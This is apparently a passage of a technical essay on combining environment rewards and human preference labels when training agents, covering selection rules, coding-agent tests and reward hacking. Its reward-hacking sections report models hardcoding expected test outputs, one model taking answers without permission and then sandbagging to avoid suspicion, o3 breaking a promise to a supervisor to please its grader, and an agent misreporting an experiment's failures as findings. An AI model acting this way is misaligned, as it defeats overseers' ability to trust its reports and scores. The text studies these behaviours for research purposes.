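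*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent's starting position can distort training on its successes. The agent played Bleeding Edge, a console game in which players start at one of four points on an island and run to one of three launch pads. It first learned from 9,875 hours of human play and then from 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad. It then reached a pad 89 per cent of the time, but the researchers wanted it to choose one particular pad every time.

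A program labeled 1,000 recorded attempts, so the experiment used no human judgement. The program ranked attempts that reached the chosen pad highest, then those that reached another pad, then failures. Within each group, it ranked shorter attempts higher. A reward model trained on these labels then guided 9,600 further attempts, about a day of play.

Before that final stage, Jelley and colleagues tried having the agent imitate the 20 per cent of recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest. This sped up training towards the left-hand pad with every reward model they tested. It mattered more for the right-hand pad. After a day of training, the agent reached that pad reliably with the imitation step, but only about 40 per cent of the time without it.

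The two pads looked equally difficult, but the agent's successful attempts started from different places. Those that reached the left-hand pad were spread fairly evenly across all four starting points, while only 1 per cent of those that reached the right-hand pad started from the two points on the right. So in half of its practice, the agent almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded. Fine-tuning on the 300 recordings probably contributed, because the earlier version of the agent took more varied routes. That version learned to reach the two pads more evenly, but it learned more slowly and ended up less successful.

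Some of the reward models may have picked up the same imbalance. Jelley and colleagues built these models on random image features instead of the agent's own network. For the right-hand pad, the models' accuracy fell to about 20 per cent as the number of comparisons grew. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to prefer short attempts from the bottom-left starting point, where 84 per cent of the successes began.

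Ranking within each start would not have been enough to solve this problem, because there were almost no successes from the right-hand starts to select. The designer would first have to get some, through more attempts from those starts or human demonstrations. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a method for language models that makes a few trial attempts at each task, then uses the remaining attempts on tasks with both successes and failures. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, two attempts give one success and one failure with probability 2p(1−p), which is 50 per cent when p is 0.5 but only about 2 per cent when p is 0.01. The method keeps hard tasks with rare successes and drops tasks the model has nearly solved. A designer could apply it here by treating each starting point as a task.

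Before training, the designer can easily compare the best and worst groups on things that should not matter. Suppose there are 150 attempts in each group, and 90 of the best but only 60 of the worst began near a tree. The difference of 30 is about 3.5 standard errors, so the designer should match the groups on starting position. The designer can check the length of attempts in the same way. If an attempt ends when the agent dies, longer attempts allow more time to collect logs, and the agent may learn caution when the designer wanted faster chopping.

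### A wide gap or many examples

Keeping fewer attempts widens the gap between the groups but leaves less evidence about each habit. Let n be the number of attempts, p the share kept at each end, and φ(z) the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off z. The gap between the groups' average returns is 2φ(z)/p standard deviations. For a habit with a weak link to the return, the difference between the groups is proportional to this gap, and its standard error is proportional to 1/√(np). Dividing one by the other gives the clarity of the contrast:

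$$\text{clarity}\;\propto\;\frac{2\varphi(z)}{p}\,\sqrt{np}\;\propto\;\sqrt{n}\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\sqrt{p}}$$

The contrast is clearest when φ(z)/p = 2z, which gives z ≈ 0.61 and p ≈ 0.27, or the top and bottom 27 per cent. Truman Kelley derived this figure in 1939 for test design, to compare how the strongest and weakest students answer a question.

| Share kept at each end | Gap in average return, in standard deviations | Clarity compared with the best share |
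|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.3 | 42% |
| 5% | 4.1 | 72% |
| 10% | 3.5 | 87% |
| 27% | 2.4 | 100% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 89% |

The exact share kept matters little near the peak. Zhao and colleagues kept 150 or 180 of 500 attempts at each end, or 30 or 36 per cent, which reduces clarity by at most 2 per cent. Weighting every attempt by how far its return lies from the average would give a signal about 11 per cent clearer than the 27 per cent rule does. Dropping the middle therefore makes sense when training on each attempt takes a lot of computation or when the designer trusts the order of the returns more than their size.

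In this model, luck lowers the clarity but doesn't change the best share. If luck has three times as much variance as skill, the designer needs four times as many attempts to see a useful habit as clearly as without luck. Repeating runs is a poor remedy. If the designer has N runs in total and uses k for each behaviour, the clarity is proportional to √(N/(k+3)), which is highest with one run each. Luck already averages out over many pairs, so new attempts add more than repeats. Repeats are more useful when the designer keeps only a few winners or has the agent copy winners without contrasting them with losers. Matching attempts by starting point needs no extra runs if there are enough attempts from each one.

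The 27 per cent rule assumes that returns follow a bell curve, that attempts are independent, that each habit has a weak, straight-line relation to the return, and that learning amounts to comparing averages. In many tasks, returns don't follow a bell curve. If only five of 100 attempts succeed, the top 27 contain 22 failures. Neural networks also do more than compare averages. They go through the same pairs many times, can memorise them, and can learn combinations of habits. The loss also gives less weight to pairs that the agent already separates well. A designer can start near 27 per cent, but should test a smaller and a larger share.

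Experiments on language models give some support for keeping both the highest-reward and lowest-reward answers. Xu, Savani and colleagues (*Not All Rollouts are Useful*, 2025) generated many answers to each question and trained on the subset with the most varied rewards. They proved that this subset always consists of some of the highest rewards and some of the lowest. If it contained a below-average reward while a lower one was available, swapping in the lower one could not reduce the variance. The same holds for replacing an above-average reward with a higher one.

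On school mathematics problems, keeping 16 of 64 answers by this rule worked better than keeping the 16 best, 16 at random or 16 spread evenly across the range. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a quarter to a half of the answers, or 12.5 to 25 per cent from each end if the split is equal. They measured progress against training time, and generating answers took little time compared with training on them, which favours smaller shares than the bell-curve model does. They also select answers separately for each question, and warn that pooling questions of very different difficulty could fill the subset with answers to only a few of them.

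### How bad the losers should be

A selection rule can also make the comparisons too easy. When Metcalf and colleagues trained a walking agent on random pairs of clips, its return was 0.87 of a reward-trained agent's. Training on the 100 pairs people agreed on most lowered this to 0.56, and training on the 100 they agreed on least lowered it to 0.49. The two sets shared 27 pairs because only 173 were usable. People probably agree most when one robot is obviously failing, and such pairs teach the agent little about the difference between a fair attempt and a good one.

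Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied the size of the gap. They generated 200 answers to each prompt with a language model and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the average and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven give 21 possible pairings of a preferred and a rejected answer. They trained four models on each pairing with the direct preference loss.

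The best pairing usually put the preferred answer two standard deviations above the average and the rejected answer two below. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this won 48.2 per cent of comparisons on a standard test that adjusts for answer length. Pairing the best answer with the worst scored about 3 points lower, and pairing answers at two and one standard deviations above the average scored 34.6 per cent. Training loss was lowest for the best-and-worst pairs, which suggests that the model could separate them easily and overfitted to them.

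Generating more answers made the usual rule of pairing the best answer with the worst less effective, because the worst of a large sample is more extreme. Xiao and colleagues therefore took the best of all the answers as the winner but the worst of only five as the loser. With 400 answers per prompt, this scored 49.1 per cent, against 42.0 for the usual rule. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below average, but if scores follow a bell curve, it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. The evidence is therefore stronger for avoiding the most extreme loser than for choosing one at any exact distance below average.

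In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), the rating gap between winner and loser mattered much less. Raising the minimum gap from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, yet the win rate stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 per cent, peaking at a minimum of 3. The wider gap came almost entirely from worse losers, whose average rating fell from 3.70 to 0.92 while the winners' hardly changed. Raising the minimum also increased the share of winners written by a stronger teacher model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gap's effect.

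Very small gaps are also worth avoiding, because the direct preference loss pushes hardest on the pairs that the agent ranks most wrongly, whatever the difference in reward. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example in which the model assigns a 50 per cent chance to the right order of two solutions 10 points apart, and an 8 per cent chance to the right order of two that are nearly tied. The near-tie gets almost twice the push, 0.92 against 0.50. The paper's remedy is to weight each pair by its difference in reward.

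The value of a wide gap also depends on the amount of data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) spread the true scores of a set of answers evenly without changing their order. A model trained on comparisons based on the evenly spaced scores ranked the answers more accurately, but the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. This suggests that pairs of clearly different answers are most useful when people supply the labels, because human labels are few and people make more mistakes on close pairs.

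Learning fine distinctions still requires pairs of answers that are close in quality. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that plausible wrong answers taught a language model much more than other wrong answers did. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) may explain why extreme selection can miss these distinctions. If the winner is the best of N answers, the reward gap a model learns between two answers grows with N, and faster when the original model often produces answers that rank between them. Few answers may rank between a correct solution and a near miss, so a larger N may do little to separate them.

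Apart from the work on clips and on combinatorial problems, these results concern single text answers. Both answers in a pair start from the same prompt, and the environment adds no luck. A very low score for a text answer may come from broken text or a reward model error, while in a Minecraft attempt it may mean that a monster killed the agent in the first minute. Avoiding the very worst attempts seems sensible in both cases, but the two-standard-deviation rule has no comparable test on long trajectories.

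### Learning from failures alone

A designer could also train an agent only on its failures. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, training two language models on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight generated answers to each. Training on wrong answers alone gave about the same accuracy on a single try as standard methods that use both right and wrong answers. One model solved 94.0 per cent of a set of test problems on its first try, against 93.9 per cent with a standard method.

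Training on right answers alone made the other model more accurate on a single try but less varied. With more than eight tries per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method shifts probability. Rewarding a right answer takes probability from every alternative, including other right answers. Penalising a wrong answer moves probability from it to the alternatives, mostly to those that were already likely. If a wrong step has a probability of 0.5 and two other steps have 0.3 and 0.2, cutting the wrong step to 0.2 and sharing out the rest in proportion raises the others to 0.48 and 0.32.

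Training on failures alone works only if the agent's likely alternatives are good. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that it brought no noticeable gain where the model was weak at the task, and that training on successes alone worked better. Song and colleagues' shopping agent likewise needed examples to copy before contrasts between successes and failures could help. Failures should be informative for an agent that already works, but the mathematics results again come from single answers. Penalising every action in a long failed attempt also penalises the many sensible ones, and without successful attempts to learn from, nothing offsets this.

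### Which label source allows harder selection

A program can rank every attempt by its environment reward, so the designer can generate thousands and keep only the most extreme. This makes any fault in the reward more prominent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts get the highest returns by exploiting a bug. They make up less than 4 per cent of the top 27 per cent of attempts, but all of the top 1 per cent.

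People can judge far fewer attempts than a reward can score, so they can't select as small a top fraction. The top 1 per cent of 80 attempts, for example, is less than one attempt. In the bell-curve model, the clarity of the contrast grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so 1,000 attempts ranked by reward give 3.5 times the clarity of 80 ranked by people. The reward can therefore reveal a useful habit equally well even if its correlation with real quality is only 0.28 times that of the judges. But a large sample reveals a habit that exploits the reward just as clearly, and adding more attempts reinforces that habit further.

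A person can reject a winning attempt if the agent cheated or just got lucky. Watching 40 half-minute Minecraft attempts takes 20 minutes, while reading 40 transcripts at an hour each would cost $4,000 at the expert rate assumed earlier. The recording should cover the whole attempt, including where it began, so that the judge can tell why it won. For example, a clip of the agent holding five logs doesn't show whether it found them in a chest.

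## Coding and tool-using language models

Language models that write code, browse the web or do office work leave a text record of each attempt, so a judge can see how the agent reached its result. Reading the record may take an hour, while a program can often check the result in seconds. The environment reward is then 1 if the code passes its tests, the answer matches a stored one or the computer ends up in the required state, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a verifiable reward and training on it reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

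### From a passed test to a reward

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 issues from 12 open-source software projects. The agent receives the description of an issue and the code as it stood before anyone fixed it. It reads files, runs commands and finally submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, as Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains. Fail-to-Pass tests failed on the old code and should now pass. Pass-to-Pass tests passed before and should still pass. As a training reward, this check amounts to

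$$R(\tau)=\prod_{i}\mathbf{1}[\text{test } i \text{ passes}]$$

where the product runs over both sets of tests. A patch that passes 203 of 204 tests earns 0.

The agent may take 60 steps before it receives this one number. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

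$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If 12 of 16 attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.58 and each failing one gets −1.73. Training then makes the actions in passing attempts more likely. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task, even if some of the patches are much better than others. This will often happen with an agent that already works.

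Long tasks also produce few rewards. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. If each attempt is graded only as a pass or fail, and attempts pass at that rate, the reward for 40 minutes of work carries at most 0.85 bits of information.

Tests make up for this by being cheap to run. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO on 2,400 prompts with 16 answers each, or 38,400 answers per run. If each answer had been a transcript that took an hour to read, paying an expert $100 an hour to read them all once would have cost $3.8 million. At that price, people can judge only a small sample. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note that the leading laboratories are massively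 scaling up reinforcement learning.

### What passing tests leaves out

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked whether software maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests. It recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

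The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this correction, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Based on METR's uncorrected figures, the maintainers accepted about 37 per cent of the models' test-passing patches.

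The maintainers rejected many patches mainly for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others mainly because the patches broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the issue, although every test had passed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, acceptance hardly rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in quality.

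Part of the gap comes from the study's design. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. The maintainers also lacked the automatic tools that normally flag style errors, so they may have rejected some patches for faults a program could have caught. Other choices favoured the models. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, and asked them to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include new tests. Today's models are considerably stronger than the five in the study, so the gap may have changed.

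Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that the tests that come with a patch check that particular change, so they can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem. METR found one such case among 27 issues where maintainers reviewed failed patches. In training, a test that is too lenient rewards bad patches along with good ones, while one that is too strict punishes correct patches and rewards the agent for guessing details that the issue never mentioned, such as the wording of an error message.

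Automatic scores and human verdicts also differ on work outside software. Epoch AI had models do tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the results against a rubric, a written list of requirements. In the November 2026 round, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Astra averaged 65 per cent on the staff's rubrics, 17 points below Fable. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees. The tasks come from one organisation, and its staff's tastes affect the grades. Still, the index alone would not have shown a difference that mattered to the people receiving the work.

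### Reward hacking during training

If a test doesn't check style, training on it won't correct an agent's poor style. Training does more damage when the agent finds a way to pass the test without doing the task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists tricks that current models routinely use to score well: writing the expected test results into the code, training a model on the data reserved for testing it, and playing down problems in their reports.

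*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested whether models find loopholes in their training without a hint. It used four small training games, each with a loophole. In one, the reward used a proxy for the real goal. In others, the model could tamper with its reward or assess its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes.

Laboratories have also reported this kind of behaviour in their own models. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who looked only at the score would have noticed nothing odd, but the record of the attempt showed how the model got the answers.

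Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the tasks where the agent learned it. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training on overt reward hacking made models behave worse on unrelated prompts. One partial remedy, inoculation prompting, narrows the gap between the instructions and the behaviour that the reward reinforces, for instance by including in the training prompt a statement that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model is then less likely to learn to disobey instructions, but it can still pick up unwanted habits.

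Designers should first make cheating harder by denying the agent write access to the tests and including tests it has never seen in the final check. People can then read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts, using Redwood's list as a guide to what to look for, such as expected outputs copied into the code or a skipped test.

### Agents that work out what the grader wants

An agent can hack a reward through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests. It can also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The grader can be a test program or a reward model trained on human labels. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

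Such behaviour is hard to measure because an agent that wants to please its grader acts just like one that wants to help the user whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which graders reward a certain behaviour and the developer's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The difference between the copies shows whose side the model takes:

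$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader for, leadership against})-\text{rate}(\text{grader against, leadership for})$$

Each rate is how often that copy shows the behaviour. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that the task required it.

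| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A designer who tested only the late version that believed honesty pays would have found it fairly honest. The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, about falsifying reports. The models' tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations, which used harmless features such as the type of quotation mark. The released o3 did go through safety training, so it may behave differently.

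vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. Training on tests therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, and the amount and variety of training may matter. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if such reasoning is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, and working out what the grader wants is one of them.

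Human labels have a similar weakness because an agent can learn to please the people who rate it. Replacing tests with user ratings may therefore change only whom the agent tries to please. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, their method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please.

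### How each signal spreads its own faults

A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, shows how a trait spreads under either signal. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. If T is the average level of a trait across the agent's attempts, one training step changes it by

$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\text{Cov}(\omega_t,s)=\mathbb{E}[\omega_t s]-T_t$$

Here s is the level of the trait in an attempt, and ω is the factor by which training changes that attempt's probability. The average of ω is 1. The trait becomes more common if attempts that have it gain probability.

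Suppose that 20 per cent of a coding agent's patches contain code that recognises the tests and that, separately, 20 per cent have a summary that overstates how carefully the agent checked its work. Suppose also that one round of training changes each attempt's probability in proportion to its success rate. The success rates below are invented.

| Trait | Signal | Success with the trait | Success without it | Share after one round |
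|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that recognises the tests | Tests | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Code that recognises the tests | Human reviewer | 30% | 50% | 13% |
| Overstated summary | Tests | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Overstated summary | Human reviewer | 70% | 50% | 26% |

In the first row, the average success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, so the new share of patches with the special code is 0.18/0.66, or 27 per cent. After five rounds at the same rates, the share would be about two-thirds. The reviewer's verdicts make the special code less common but encourage misleading summaries, which the tests don't check. Showing the reviewer the code and the test log but not the agent's summary keeps the summary from affecting the verdict.

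A designer can't tell from the score alone which trait is spreading. *Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates this in a small simulation that keeps each action's chance of reward fixed and changes only which actions carry the trait. Reward follows the same course each time, even though the trait's course varies. A designer who worries about a particular trait therefore has to measure it directly during training, for example by searching saved patches for skipped tests.

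### Feedback from users and experts

Users of a coding tool produce labels as they work by accepting a patch, editing it, undoing it or asking the agent to try again. This feedback comes from real tasks, but a user who accepts a patch may not have read it closely. If bugs take weeks to appear, faulty patches can have the same first-day acceptance rate as sound ones. A better measure is whether the code is still in place a month later, though users also replace good code when their plans change.

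Acceptance rates also depend on what people ask for. Suppose users accept 90 per cent of small edits and 50 per cent of large ones. An agent asked mostly for small edits will look better than an equally good agent asked for large ones. Showing a user two patches for the same request removes this difference, but gives the user more to read. Users can still favour an agreeable manner in their ratings, as probably happened with the 2025 ChatGPT update.

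Users may be satisfied with an agent that hasn't saved them time. METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools, which surprised the researchers. A designer who wants an agent to save people time should therefore measure how long tasks take as well as user satisfaction.

Experts notice more than most users, but their verdicts also vary. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. If each verdict on such a patch is right 68 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three reviewers is right only 76 per cent of the time. METR also asked maintainers how close each patch was to being acceptable. They rated about 85 per cent of the human patches at least 80 per cent of the way there, so much of the disagreement concerned small final changes. The models' patches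 still scored only about half as well by this measure as by the tests, so disagreement over details can't explain the whole gap between test results and maintainers' verdicts.

Asking maintainers to compare two patches for the same issue avoids part of this problem. Maintainers can say which patch is better even if they are strict enough to reject both or lenient enough to accept both. Such comparisons are most useful when all the patches pass the tests, because the test reward is then the same for each patch and gives the agent nothing to learn from.

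Human evaluators should usually compare an agent's own attempts with each other. The Remote Labor Index instead has them compare an agent's work on freelance projects, such as animation and architecture, with a paid professional's work. This suits evaluation better than training. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the index first appeared. If an agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time on every project, only a third of groups of 16 attempts would include a success. In the other groups, every attempt would be judged a failure, even though the evaluators could probably have ranked them.

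### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric breaks a judgement into requirements that a person or a model can check one at a time. If c_i is 1 when the work meets requirement i, and w_i is its weight, the score is

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Scoring an agent's work against a rubric gives credit for partial success, which a single pass-or-fail test doesn't. But the agent can also raise its score by meeting easy requirements and neglecting the hard one that decides whether anyone can use the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) acknowledge this possibility in their results in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In October 2026 the two leading models met 65 per cent of the rubric items on average, but Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

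A model can apply the rubric cheaply enough for training, but its judgements need the same checks as any other cheap labeller's. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model should not grade its own attempts without a comparison against human verdicts. In an extreme case, Zhong had a small model give itself a reward from 0 to 9 after each answer, with no criteria. The 60 training runs started from the same model but produced very different behaviour. Some of the resulting models wrote that they had feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and another wrote that its draft deserved full marks. A written rubric and a separate judge would have made such drift less likely.

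The form of the judgement matters as well. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models and uncover behaviour that the researchers had hidden in their instructions. They tried three rewards:

- a score for how concerning the findings were
- a pass-or-fail reward on models with a planted behaviour
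- a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same model

The agent hacked both single-score rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparisons were harder to hack, perhaps because a judge comparing two investigations can see which one has evidence for its conclusion. The best version of the agent scored 72.7 for investigation quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its investigations also became more realistic, although training included no separate reward for realism.

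Besides using comparisons, the researchers had to include models with nothing to hide in the training, or the agent would have raised too many false alarms. In the best version, these models made up half of the training. An automated judge made the comparisons, so the experiment supports comparing attempts more than it supports using human judges. It also shows that a pass-or-fail reward can fail even when the designer knows the right answer, if the agent can earn the reward without doing the work that should lead to that answer.

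### A task that needs both

Designers often use tests to judge correctness and people to judge style. This division is useful, but the evidence only partly supports it. METR's maintainers found functional errors in code that had passed every test, so people can help assess correctness too. Programs can also enforce many style rules, such as line length or naming. Automated checks work for faults that someone has foreseen and can describe exactly, so people are more useful for faults that nobody foresaw but a careful reader would notice.

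In one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that only checked whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have passed this work.

Suppose a designer wants to train an agent for this kind of work, including a chart of the results.

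| Part of the task | What a program can check | What a person should judge |
|---|---|---|
| Running the experiment | Nearly every run returns an answer | Whether the set-up can answer the question |
| Analysing the results | The reported percentages match the data | Whether the main finding follows from them |
| Drawing the chart | The plotted values and labels are right | Whether a reader can quickly see the point |

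A human judge could easily miss an error in the third decimal place of a percentage, but a program would catch it. A chart needs human judgement even when every value in it is right. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style, and it produced a graph too crowded to communicate well. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple one.

The boundary between the two columns can move. A designer might not have thought to count the empty answers before someone read Astra's report. Once a reviewer has spotted them, a few lines of code can catch the same fault in every later attempt, and the next reviewer can spend that time judging whether the experiment was worth running.

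## Using both signals in one training run

Coding agents, robots and game-playing agents can all learn from environment reward and human preference labels in the same training run. For a coding agent, the reward can come from tests and the labels from reviewers. How to combine the two signals depends on what each one measures reliably.

| Way of combining the signals | What the environment reward is trusted for | What people are trusted for |
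|---|---|---|
| Add a human score to the reward | Part of the goal | The rest of the goal, at a fixed price |
| Use preferences only as guidance | The whole goal | Hints about how to reach it |
| Let people choose between reward functions | Nothing, until people have seen the results | The goal |
| Let people take over during a run | The goal | Corrections when the agent is going wrong |
| Rank by reward and audit the winners | Most of the ranking | Finding its mistakes |

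### Adding a human score to the reward

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated off-road robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Human labels covered 350 pairs of clips, each with the reasons for the choice, such as safe clearance or a smoother path. A reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The robot then trained on the sum

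$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{env}}+\lambda\,\hat r_{\text{human}}$$

where λ sets how much the human score counts. The researchers normalised both rewards before adding them. With λ = 0.2, the robot succeeded in 77.5 per cent of runs, compared with 67.5 per cent for the environment reward alone. If each figure comes from 120 runs, the gain is about 1.7 standard errors.

A reward model trained only on the choices did not help, with success rates of 66.7 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 65.0 per cent at λ = 0.2. Success improved with the addition of either the reasons or a penalty on scores that were large or changed quickly from step to step. With the penalty but no reasons, it reached 81.7 per cent at λ = 0.2. Comparisons constrain only the total score for each clip, so a model can fit them with scores that vary sharply within a clip. Such scores are probably a poor addition to another reward.

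If λ is badly chosen, one term can far outweigh the other. Suppose a Minecraft agent earns a reward of 1 per log, and judges want it to leave a nearby village alone. The judges also like calm clips, so the reward model scores each step slightly higher when the agent stands still. The table shows invented totals for three attempts of 600 steps each.

| Attempt | Logs | Human score | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.06 | Total at λ = 0.2 |
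|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chops trees in the forest | 4 | 240 | 6.4 | **18.4** | 52 |
| Takes apart a house | 5 | 220 | **7.2** | 18.2 | 49 |
| Stands still | 0 | 300 | 3.0 | 18.0 | **60** |

The agent wrecks the house at the smallest weight and does nothing at the largest. The forest attempt wins only if λ is between 0.05 and 0.067.

People can help find that range. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses preference questions to shrink the set of acceptable weights step by step. Here, preferring the forest attempt to the wrecked house rules out every λ below 0.05, and preferring it to standing still rules out every λ above 0.067.

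Weights don't always need to be so precise. *MAPL* (2026) combines scores for a robot's speed, stability and smoothness, and its results were similar as long as the more influential criteria had larger weights.

In other cases, no weight λ works. Suppose the Minecraft attempts last twice as long. The agent now gets 8 logs from the forest alone, or 10 if it also takes apart the house. The human score is 600 for standing still and 480 for gathering only from the forest, and wrecking the house still lowers it by 20. Gathering only from the forest beats also wrecking the house if λ is above 0.1, but it beats standing still only if λ is below 0.067.

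Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, proved a limit on how much task reward an agent can lose when the designer adds a preference penalty with weight β:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\beta\,C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

C_max is the largest penalty for one step. With β = 0.01, C_max = 6.9 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the loss is 6.9, which is too loose to be useful if the whole task is worth 1. In practice the loss may be much smaller. In a small maze with a locked door, agents trained with a penalty weight of 0.01 succeeded 98 per cent of the time, against 90.5 per cent without the penalty, averaged over three training runs. The "preference" in that experiment was a formula for distance to the goal, not a human judgement.

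### When an objection should be a hard limit

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one signal can offset any penalty from the other. At λ = 0.06, the penalty for wrecking the house is 20 × 0.06, or 1.2 logs, so the agent would wreck the house to get two extra logs.

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) puts objectives in strict order instead. Its simulated delivery robot should keep off lawns, but not if that means taking a route with a kerb it can't climb. The method steers a trained policy as it runs, without further training. The policy proposes 16 short paths, and the method adjusts each one to cross less grass without raising the risk of getting stuck. It then discards paths whose risk is clearly above the lowest and compares the rest by how much lawn they cross.

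With strict ordering, the robot drove an average of 2.6 metres on grass over 60 deliveries and got stuck at a high step twice. With tuned weights, it drove an average of 6.3 to 6.8 metres on grass and got stuck about six to eight times. Strict ordering made the average trip about 9 metres longer. On robot-arm tasks, where the two costs varied less between attempts, a tuned weight did as well as strict ordering.

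A human objection should be a hard limit when no amount of reward would make up for the violation. The designer can ask the judges how many extra logs would justify wrecking a house. If they give a number, the designer can use it to set the objection's weight in the weighted sum. If they say no number would, the designer should exclude every attempt that wrecks a house from the winners and rank the rest by reward.

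The limit also has to be easy to check. A program can reliably detect a broken village block, but people disagree about whether a building looks ugly, so a strict limit on ugliness would exclude many sound attempts. Filtering the training data makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, so the finished system should also block actions that would cause permanent damage.

### Preferences as guidance

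A designer who trusts the environment reward but finds it too sparse can use preferences only to speed up learning. The shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) makes this possible if a model trained on preferences supplies Φ, the measure of how promising a situation is. Over an attempt of T steps, the shaping rewards cancel in pairs:

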